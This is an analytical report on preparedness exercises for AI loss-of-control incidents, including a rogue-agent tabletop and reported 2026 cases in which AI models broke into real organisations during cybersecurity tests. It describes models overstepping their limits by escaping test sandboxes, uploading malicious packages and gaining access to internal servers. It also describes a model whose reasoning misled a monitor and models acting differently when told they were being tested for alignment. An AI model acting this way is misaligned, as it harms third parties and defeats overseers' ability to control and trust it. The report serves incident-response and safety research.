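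Waiting for better evidence would give rogue agents more time to spread, so participants in every run wanted the government to invest in faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled attacks.

Besides whether AI agents had carried out the attack, participants wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. A Chinese company's agents might escape by accident, or a Chinese agency might release agents on purpose and then lose control of them. Either way, Washington would need help from the government it blamed for the attack, a harder situation than any of the three cases that participants compared.

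### Measures that fitted every culprit

Participants also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible:

- Strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, such as command and communications.
- Isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised.
- Prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

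Calling these three actions "no-regret" understates their risks. They make sense whoever is responsible, but isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it. Participants knew that emergency measures would have serious economic and social effects, but had no estimate of their size. A president should still start with these actions, because the government can begin all three without accusing anyone.

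### What the government lacked

In every run, participants wanted to shut down the machines most at risk and leave the rest running. They doubted that the government could do this, because it would need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use, who made them and how to switch them off, and many of the manufacturers might be foreign. When participants considered which infrastructure to disconnect first, they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is little help in choosing between individual facilities, such as two pumping stations.

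Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, since an attacker who controls a robot's software could make it ignore a shutdown order sent over the network. Two groups discussed the risks such switches pose to security and civil rights. If the government had a switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city, a hacker could use it too, unless someone had to press it by hand.

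Participants also wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly. Much of the evidence would be on private networks, so the government would depend on the networks' owners for information about what the agents were doing. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications too, so officials would need a separate, trusted system for their calls. This problem affects nearly everything else on the list.

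All four groups wanted backups for essential systems, such as those for finance, food and health care, because the infected systems might be beyond repair. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, so that officials on both sides would already have discussed the danger of a rogue AI. Even if China was a suspect, American officials could use the channel to ask questions before they moved forces.

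### Fighting back

Participants in every run also wanted to attack the agents, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A month later, Vermeer (2025), who co-wrote the report, examined three of the most extreme options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. The United States could conceivably use any of the three on its own, at short notice and worldwide.

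The first was to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and buildings might still shield many of the computers. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

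Shutting down the internet would do great harm to society and probably would not work completely, because the network has many alternative routes. AI programs built to hunt the rogue agents would be more precise, but they are speculative and could also get out of control. Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had already spread around the world.

This makes local measures more important. Vermeer left out cutting power to particular data centres because the paper dealt only with global options, but for a developer or a cloud company it is the obvious first step. It works only while the agents are still in a few known places, so officials need to hear about the agents early.

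### What to ask of the public

Two groups discussed the public at length. In Turn 1 they mainly wanted to prevent panic, and in Turn 2 they disagreed about whether civilians should help fight the agents. Some participants favoured something like wartime civil defence, in which people might destroy robots and other machines that posed a threat. Others objected that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and could make the damage worse. Neither group settled the question, though both agreed that the government would need a plan for communicating with the public.

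The objection to vigilantes seems stronger. A person in the street can't tell an infected delivery robot from an uninfected one carrying medicine. Officials could instead ask people to take safe steps, such as unplugging a certain device or no longer using a certain model of car. But they would first need to know which products the agents have infected, which again depends on the manufacturers.

The fear of panic is also open to doubt. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticised AI companies' disaster planning for repeating a thirty-year-old script from cybersecurity policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable and the public will panic. The participants in Turn 1 may have made the same assumption about the public. An exercise with no members of the public cannot test that assumption. Officials who expect panic may withhold practical information that people need.

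### A warning from inside a laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 simulation started much earlier in the crisis than RAND's exercise. Before any attack had occurred, participants had to establish whether an ambiguous report about a frontier developer was true. The scenario later added weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

Some participants played the Chinese government, while in Robot Insurgency everyone advised the American president. Having a team play China is an advantage when the main question is whether Beijing would cooperate, because an American team can ask for help with a rogue AI and find out whether the Chinese team believes the request. The institute's public account does not describe any such exchange.

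The institute used this simulation and another tabletop exercise to test its belief that policymakers knew much less about loss of control than AI companies and researchers did. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that the exercises confirmed the gap. The belief is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it because the paper gives no details of what participants misunderstood.

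After the attack on Los Angeles, with 26 people dead, everybody knows there is an emergency but not what caused it. When officials instead receive an ambiguous warning from a laboratory, they have a likely cause but no proof of an emergency. They may be reluctant to disconnect a company's data centre before anyone has been hurt, even though this is when disconnecting it would do the most good.

### Degrees of lost control

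People also disagree about what counts as losing control. The European Union's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that a literal reading would cover fairly minor events. Their examples include a coding system that deleted a company's database after users told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

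The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control much more narrowly. Its 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026). Under that definition, the deleted database would not count as a loss of control.

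Stix and colleagues propose three grades instead:

| Grade | Damage and difficulty of containment |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and of the greatest severity, such as human extinction |

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and identified 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were specific enough to estimate their economic cost. All 12 exceeded about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted value of the highest economic threshold that the US government used in 2011 to define a national-level event. They therefore class anything below that threshold as Deviation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, and the other four ended in human extinction.

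The grades are useful for discussing risks in advance, but less so during an incident. When the first cars crashed in Los Angeles, nobody could have known the final cost or how hard it would be to remove the agents. Stix and colleagues also meant to measure severity and persistence separately, but they lacked the data and used the same cost estimate for both. Their map therefore cannot show an agent that has caused almost no damage but may be very hard to remove, such as one that has copied itself to hundreds of rented servers and done nothing else. This is the case a developer would most need to recognise.

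Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels based on what people have observed. At Level 1, worrying behaviour such as deception or resistance to shutdown appears only in research. At Level 3, it forms a consistent pattern in several products, and at Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures do not work. The levels describe the overall danger, much as Britain's terrorism threat levels do, so they fit a single incident poorly. A model that undermined its safety controls and acted by itself during an internal test could meet the criteria for both Level 1 and Level 4.

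A developer needs a rule that the night shift can apply in the first hour. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. In a simple version, staff could check whether the model has acted outside the systems it is allowed to use, whether they can stop every copy of it, and whether it is resisting their attempts to stop it. If staff can't tell whether they can stop every copy, they should assume they can't and call the government.

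The answer to the last question also affects how to contain the model. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, from cases where an AI deliberately resists. In an accident, an automatic cut-off may be enough, because the problem stops once the agents can no longer interact. An AI that resists may have left dormant copies elsewhere, so responders have to remove those copies before reconnecting anything. Participants in Turn 2 did not know the agents' motives and could not tell which kind of case they faced.

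### What the developer would have to supply

Several companies' models escaped from test environments in 2026. If the agents in Robot Insurgency had similarly escaped from an American developer the day before the attack, the developer might have known within hours what the president's advisers spent Turn 1 trying to guess. It could also have helped with much of what the advisers lacked.

| What officials need to know | What the developer could supply |
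|---|---|
| Who or what is responsible? | The version of the model, the task it had, and records of its actions |
| Did somebody do this deliberately? | Records of who gave the agents instructions and who changed their permissions |
| Where are the agents now? | The accounts, addresses and passwords they used, so that network owners can search for them |
| What might they attack next? | Results of hacking tests, and any software flaws the agents had already found |
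| What has to be shut down? | The kind and number of computers a copy needs to run |
| How will they react? | Earlier cases in which the model hid its actions or resisted shutdown |

The shutdown could be far less damaging if each copy of the model needs a rack of specialised chips. A copy could then control a delivery robot from a distance but could not run inside one, so officials could concentrate on data centres instead of disabling every robot in the country. The developer also has its own copy of the model, so investigators could begin studying it without first capturing one.

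However, officials should not accept the company's explanation without checking it. A developer may honestly mistake an intruder's work for its model's, or the reverse. It also has a reason to prefer the theory that a foreign state hijacked its agents, because that makes the company look like a victim. If the president's advisers believed that theory, they might choose the confrontation with China that they most needed to avoid. The company should therefore hand over the original records with its conclusion, and say what evidence would show that the conclusion was wrong.

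The company would be tempted to wait for certainty, as it would after discovering a dangerous capability. Making decisions beforehand helps it resist that temptation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers announce which dangerous capabilities they will test for, which results will trigger a stronger response and what security measures will follow. Officials could then compare a warning with these announcements. But scheduled tests can miss an escape that happens between them, and Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

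Some agents would have no cooperative developer. They might run on an open-weight model modified by a stranger, or come from a laboratory in a hostile country. In these cases, the government would need its own analysts, and the participants' request for rapid analysis would matter most.

Smith and colleagues planned further runs in which participants might have better tools for attribution or better-protected infrastructure. Adding an AI developer to the exercise would take little extra work. The exercise could start the day before the attack, when an engineer notices that an agent has used a password nobody gave it. People from a real AI company could then decide when to contact the federal government and what to send. The organisers could repeat the exercise with the company saying nothing until after the attack, and compare what the president's advisers recommend about China in the two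 runs.

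## The break-ins by AI models in 2026, compared with what had been rehearsed

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a developer or an outside tester asks a model to hack a fictional target, usually with some safeguards switched off, to find out what a malicious user could do with it. The break-ins were far smaller than the crises in most exercises, but they put real pressure on developers' incident response.

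OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, when it said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then began checking its own records.

### Anthropic's search of old logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives most of the dates. On Thursday 23 July, the first day of the review, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity tests. By Friday they had identified three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On Monday they notified the three victims and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

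Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by then, neither of whom had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third. The test runs were over, so there was no attack left to contain. In one case, PyPI, a public registry of Python software, had limited the damage without knowing the cause. It automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but the package had been available for about an hour and 15 systems had run it.

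In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, staff found more tests with internet access, including a fourth break-in, from January, that the earlier search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan first picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine, and the search found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also had to change its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, and Claude appeared to believe that the real systems were part of a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.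 It now thought that Claude had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued its task recklessly.

Publishing early was still sensible. It gave other developers a reason to search their own logs in August instead of October, and Anthropic had labelled the account as its current understanding. But officials would most want a developer to tell them the number of cases and their cause, and Anthropic revised both within six weeks.

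By the end of August, Anthropic had changed how it runs these tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that now watches for models that try to leave a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model what is off limits, and to monitor the test as it runs. Like the British officials who planned for influenza, Anthropic had prepared seriously for a somewhat different problem. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

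### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which helped RAND develop the FlowGPT exercises, also had an incident that July. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon declared an incident. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Before publishing its account on 4 August, it told GitHub, the software platform the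 agents had used, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

This is the fastest response in any of the published accounts, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The agent triggered a general monitoring alert by using Tor, and an agent with an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. In the most serious attempt, an outsider who maintains an open-source project caught and rejected the malicious code.

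Anthropic had stopped its own cybersecurity tests two days before this activity began. Its Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions that the institute catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic's July report mentions no warning to any tester before the company contacted Irregular on 27 July. If Anthropic had called the institute on the 24th, the institute might have paused the test or watched it more closely. But OpenAI's announcement on the 21st had already given every tester a reason to do so.

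The institute has since begun to restrict internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, check that each task has a legitimate solution, and audit past tests. Its report does not say when it told Anthropic and OpenAI what their models had done.

### Meta and Google

Much less is public about these two companies. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). It promised a "full retrospective" (Fortune, 2026). *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement very brief and vague. The statement left out when the break-in happened, who noticed it, and when the victim found out.

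Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, and Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, quotes a Google security executive saying that her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its testing partner, again Irregular, on changes to the tests. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. If so, Google had known for about seven weeks before it told the public. It has not disclosed when it told the victims, and that date matters more. If it told them in July, the delay in telling the public mainly deprived other developers and officials of useful information. If it waited until September, the three companies spent the summer with weaknesses that an AI model had already found.

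### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's case is the best documented, and the company published a technical report on it in late August. Its staff faced several decisions that they could have rehearsed in a tabletop exercise.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert, on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' passwords and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that agents had been using the server to exchange messages, or why this mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

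The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether any of its data was affected. The third alert came shortly after noon GMT on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. Under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, staff would probably have had to pause the test much sooner.

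On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and called Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords after its own investigation, and had also come across the address of an OpenAI server. It became clear only after the call that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI had trouble stopping every copy of the model. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. Six days later they found and shut down another version.

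OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from a cybersecurity advisory firm, quotes one of the firm's experts, Jake Williams, who calls the lack of extra monitoring "nothing short of negligence". That seems harsh about the first alert, since a hacking test is supposed to produce scanning. It is harder to excuse restarting the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.

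The company is adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams take part, and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart.

### Where the scenarios matched and where they did not

| Question | Published exercises | The 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the incident? | Usually a malicious attacker, such as the criminals using FlowGPT | A model trying to complete a test that its developer or a tester had set |
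| How many AI companies had the problem? | Usually one, or none that anybody could identify | Four, three of which blamed or shared the same testing firm |
| How did it come to light? | Through an alert, an announcement or a sudden catastrophe | Through alerts at OpenAI and the UK institute, and old logs at Anthropic |
| Did responders know the cause? | Not in the first turn of Robot Insurgency | Developers knew which model it was once they found the logs, but victims did not |

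Of the difficulties that had been rehearsed, escalation appeared most clearly in the break-ins. The European officials who played FlowGPT had wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance. On 27 June, OpenAI's alarm worked and responders correctly traced it to a test, but OpenAI had no rule for deciding when a test had become an incident.

Attribution was also difficult, though for days rather than months, and the suspects were not rival states. The participants in Robot Insurgency correctly expected to depend on the owners of private networks for evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the answer and could not be confident of it until they compared their evidence. The delay would have been more dangerous if Hugging Face had been a power company and officials had suspected China.

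As with FlowGPT, relying on the developer's word was a problem. Anthropic's first explanation was more favorable to its models than its second. But Anthropic published the correction itself and agreed to give METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Other rehearsed difficulties did not arise. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or on the availability of its products. It therefore never had to decide whether to withdraw a model that hospitals relied on. Stopping a test delays research, which should be a much easier decision for a developer's staff. No president had to consider military action. The 2026 cases therefore provide little evidence of how well companies or governments would handle those decisions.

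### Problems missing from the exercises

In the published scenarios from CISA, RAND and NTI, the emergency is already visible to the players. The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation came closer to the 2026 cases because it began with an ambiguous report about a developer. None of these exercises is known to have required players to search millions of old records for an incident that might not exist and decide when they had searched enough to tell the public. Anthropic disclosed its cases after a narrow search and found another later. Waiting for a broader search would have made a company's report more accurate, but it would also have delayed notice to the victims unless the company told them separately.

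Whoever calls those victims has to convince them that an AI developer broke into their systems months ago without their noticing, and that the call is not a scam. Anthropic identified its first three victims on a Friday and notified them the following Monday. An exercise could set the discovery on a Friday evening and have participants decide who would make the calls that night, how the victims could verify them, and what evidence the developer would hand over.

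The scenarios also leave out a supplier that several developers share. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved Irregular's tests, but each company disclosed its own case on a different date. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different ideas of how the tests should run. An exercise to rehearse this would need to include at least two developers and the testing firm. The organisers could give the firm the first sign of trouble, then see whom it calls and whether the developers tell each other.

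The exercises assume that independent testers will check on companies, as FlowGPT's players wanted, but in the British case of July 2026 such a tester was the source of the incident. When a government's testing institute has to investigate itself, ministers will need somebody else to advise them. The institute has said it intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

### Calls for new exercises

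IANS recommended in August that organisations update their incident response exercises to include agents that pursue legitimate goals in unintended ways, without a malicious attacker. Its advice is for companies in general and does not include a scenario. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called instead for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI uses the events of that summer in any of its own preparedness exercises.

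Anthropic similarly ran its new monitoring tools on the records of its first three incidents to see whether the tools would have raised an alarm. The tools that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But one set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed Mythos 5's upload of the malicious package because the model's reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

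Staff could make the same mistake. Anthropic has published the transcript of that case, so another developer could easily turn it into an exercise. A facilitator would give the on-call team the transcript a few pages at a time, without saying how it ends, and record the point where somebody decides to stop the test.

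## How far the findings of an exercise can be trusted

Suppose a developer gives its on-call team the Mythos 5 transcript, and the team stops the test on the fourth page. The developer might conclude that the playbook lacks a rule for such cases, that the exercise has trained the team, or that the team would stop a real test in time. Each conclusion needs different evidence. Exercises reveal gaps in plans. The evidence that they train people is mixed, and there is very little evidence that they show what people would do in a real crisis.

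### Training, and the Manchester Arena bombing

Researchers can seldom check training against a real disaster, because disasters rarely follow soon after an exercise. Manchester in 2017 was an exception. On 22 March, 108 health service staff, most of them commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise with about 400 simulated casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance and hospital staff practised their procedures in real time on a simulated terrorist attack. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

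*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of whom had responded to that attack. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Those who had taken part gave their own training an average score of 3.61, against 3.06 in the other group. But the two groups rated their performance almost the same, at 4.06 and 3.94, and about nine in ten people in each group said their role had been clear.

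Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. They relied on what staff said about themselves months later, and nobody had assigned staff to the exercises at random. Some of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. But the similar performance scores don't show that the exercises were useless. Staff who had practised helped colleagues who had not, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

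The survey results are less encouraging for tabletop exercises. Of the 20 people who had attended only Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only Elsa, the tabletop exercise. Five people are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the advice of Grance and colleagues to follow a tabletop exercise with a functional one.

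Most other evidence on training is weaker. After the pandemic exercises described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared. People who have just spent a day on an exercise are likely to say so. Testing participants before and after, and having observers score their skills against a checklist, is more informative. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* summarises a study that did both and found an improvement. But a test on the day cannot show what people will remember. One responder in Manchester fell into "training mode" after a few minutes of panic, but didn't know whether this would have happened six months after the exercise.

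Research on cybersecurity exercises is less developed. Anwar and Liu (2025), in *AgentBnB*, tested a computer version of an incident response game, with AI teammates, on four graduate students. Their quiz was too easy to show whether the students had learned anything. The platform that Vykopal and colleagues use is more promising as a research tool, because it can give the same scenario to up to 100 teams at once and records how long each team takes to reach each milestone.

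### Finding gaps in a plan

Gaps found in an exercise are easier to verify than skills shown in one, because anyone can check a gap afterwards. For example, if an exercise shows that nobody answers a telephone number listed in the playbook, someone can dial the number to confirm it.

Manchester also offers some evidence that finding gaps helps. Hospital staff told Skryabina and colleagues that they had fixed a few simple problems after the exercises, including some with the blood supply, and so did not have to deal with them on the night. The region was still developing its plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, but the exercises gave commanders enough confidence to use it, and ambulance controllers did not have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take.

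Exercises do not reliably find gaps. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. Cygnus, for example, did not reveal that Britain lacked a large system for testing and tracing. If a developer reports that an exercise found seven faults, outsiders can reasonably believe that those faults exist, but they should not assume that there are no others, or that a company whose exercise found none has a sound plan.

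### Predicting what people would do

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) claims that role-play has a good forecasting record in fields such as business and politics. That may be true of familiar events. Researchers can test it by role-playing a dozen old labour disputes and comparing the results with what happened, but they have no such set of cases for the theft of a frontier model or a loss of control over an AI system.

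Researchers can test what changes players' decisions within a wargame by randomly varying the conditions each team faces. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The organisers randomly varied what they told each team about the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew. Later they also varied whether China escalated or tried to preserve the status quo. China's behaviour affected what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

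Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a single exercise, because differences in personality between teams should roughly balance out. But if each comparison had about 24 teams on either side, it would reliably detect only large effects, such as a rise from 30% to 70% in the share of teams making a particular choice. It could easily have missed a smaller effect of crew training. The design also cannot show that a real president's advisers would behave as the players did.

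### How an exercise can mislead

Whoever writes the scenario largely decides what the players can find. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. This is a problem for any scenario writer, and one of the best arguments for inviting other people to play. A port manager may immediately see a difficulty that no AI researcher would have thought of.

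That reply holds only if the players know things the author doesn't and the rules let them act on that knowledge, which is harder when they must choose from prewritten options like RAND's. Everyone present will also miss some ideas. For example, none of the published exercises is known to have included a testing firm shared by several AI developers.

The findings also depend on who plays. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their experts leaned towards an American perspective, so their results are a poor guide to how Chinese officials would play the same crisis. Likewise, a company can't learn much about what its sales director would do from an exercise attended only by the security team.

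Players also have nothing at stake, and they know that something is about to go wrong, because nobody organises an exercise around a harmless alert. If a facilitator had read out OpenAI's first alert of June 2026 at a tabletop exercise, the players would probably have stopped the test that the real on-call staff let continue.

The facilitator's influence is harder to see because it is spread over many small rulings, such as whether a cloud provider answers the phone. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured this influence in an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in, with AI systems as referees. Scripted players stated how likely each of their actions was to succeed. The referee turned that into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein then took 378 actions from nine games and changed the referee while keeping the die rolls the same.

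In one case, a player gave an action a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could choose its own target, set it at 12 and added no bonus, so the same action failed.

Epstein's experiment with AI referees shows that a game's outcome can change even when the players' actions do not. When the referees ruled on the same actions a second time, they changed 14 to 16% of the outcomes if they could set targets freely, but only 3 to 6% if they had to start from the rulebook's number. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but total successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. Organisers who checked only the total would have missed most of the panel's influence. Epstein did not test human referees, who may be more or less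 consistent, and the experiment cannot show which rulings were right.

Finally, somebody decides which events count as findings. Four findings were published from the exercise that Epstein studied, and one of them rested on only 15 rulings. The event behind that finding occurred at a different rate under most of the AI referees. A report that says "participants agreed" may rest on even less, such as two people speaking confidently while the others stayed silent. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming researcher whom Epstein cites, also thinks analysts should pay more attention to players' reasons than to their decisions. This is good advice for a developer, because a decision about whether to stop a test may depend on a detail of the script, while the reason for it, such as a belief that only the head of research may stop the test, is likely to come up again.

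### Games that people have played many times

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

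Some patterns recurred across the 43 groups. Races to build more powerful AI made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these proved fragile. Cybersecurity had a large effect on who was ahead, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. As with RAND's repeated runs, these patterns are more convincing than anything that happened in a single session.

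Repeating an exercise reduces only the errors that vary from game to game. Suppose players steal a rival's AI research in 30 of 43 games, or about 70%. The margin of error from chance is about 14 percentage points, and another 43 games would cut it to about 10. But if the rules make theft unrealistically easy, all 86 games will have the same fault, and the smaller margin will only make the wrong answer look more certain. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators themselves also reported the patterns, and they were more likely to remember events they already considered important.

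The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has also run many tabletop exercises, and it used about 25 of them to develop that scenario. This was sensible, since players could show where the story depended on somebody behaving oddly. But the exercises are not independent support for the forecast. If a game starts from its designers' view of the near future and they or their colleagues referee it, it will tend to end somewhere they find plausible. One participant in a game that lasted more than six hours wished for more confidence that the simulation responded accurately to players' creative strategies. Those responses depended on quick decisions by a busy game master.

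An independent group could check the finding better by writing its own rules and scenario for the same question and using different players and referees. If agreements between rivals were just as fragile in that game, the finding would no longer depend on one set of designers.

### Language models in the players' seats

AI models can play a game hundreds of times at little cost, which avoids the problem of small samples. But the results are evidence about how people would act only if the models play as people do.

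Early attempts to simulate players with language models gave discouraging results. Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now obsolete. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 chose 10, and GPT-4o chose 9. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions were unnaturally harmonious.

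*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students on American MBA programmes in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of cases in the first round and 16 to 33% in the second, which only three of the simulations had. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round. Only one group of students played each role, and a second group might not have agreed with the first much more often than the models did. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the disagreement was due to differences between people and models.

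Newer models also respond strongly to details of the script. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises, mostly against each other. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was fairly passive and lost every game. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of its games, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The study had no human players, so it doesn't show whether people would have been as stubborn.

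A single sentence can change how models play. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Telling them that they were "tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and all 20 became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 afterwards. An organiser who tells a model that it is taking part in a safety exercise may therefore learn mainly how it behaves in safety exercises.

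Models can still help human players. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that serves US intelligence agencies, have tried games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters. A developer could have a model play an absent regulator or foreign minister. Organisers could also run a scenario with models beforehand to find dead ends, or ask several models what the script has left out, which partly answers Schelling. People should then decide which suggestions are realistic, and the after-action report should state which decisions people made.

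### Improvements that organisers can test

A developer could use a control group to find out whether its exercises train people. Suppose it has 40 on-call engineers and picks 20 at random to do a tabletop exercise now. Three months later, all 40 face the same unannounced drill. If 15 of the trained engineers and 8 of the others pause the dangerous run in time, chance alone would give the trained group an advantage this large less than 3% of the time. The untrained engineers lose little, since they do the exercise after the drill.

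Organisers can make players less certain that something is wrong by hiding the real incident among harmless ones. The facilitator might hand out transcripts of six tests instead of one, with only one showing a model breaking into a real company. The team would lose a day of simulated research for each test it stopped needlessly. Stopping all six would show only that the team is cautious. Someone who did not write the playbook should choose the cases, because its author would probably choose ones it handles well.

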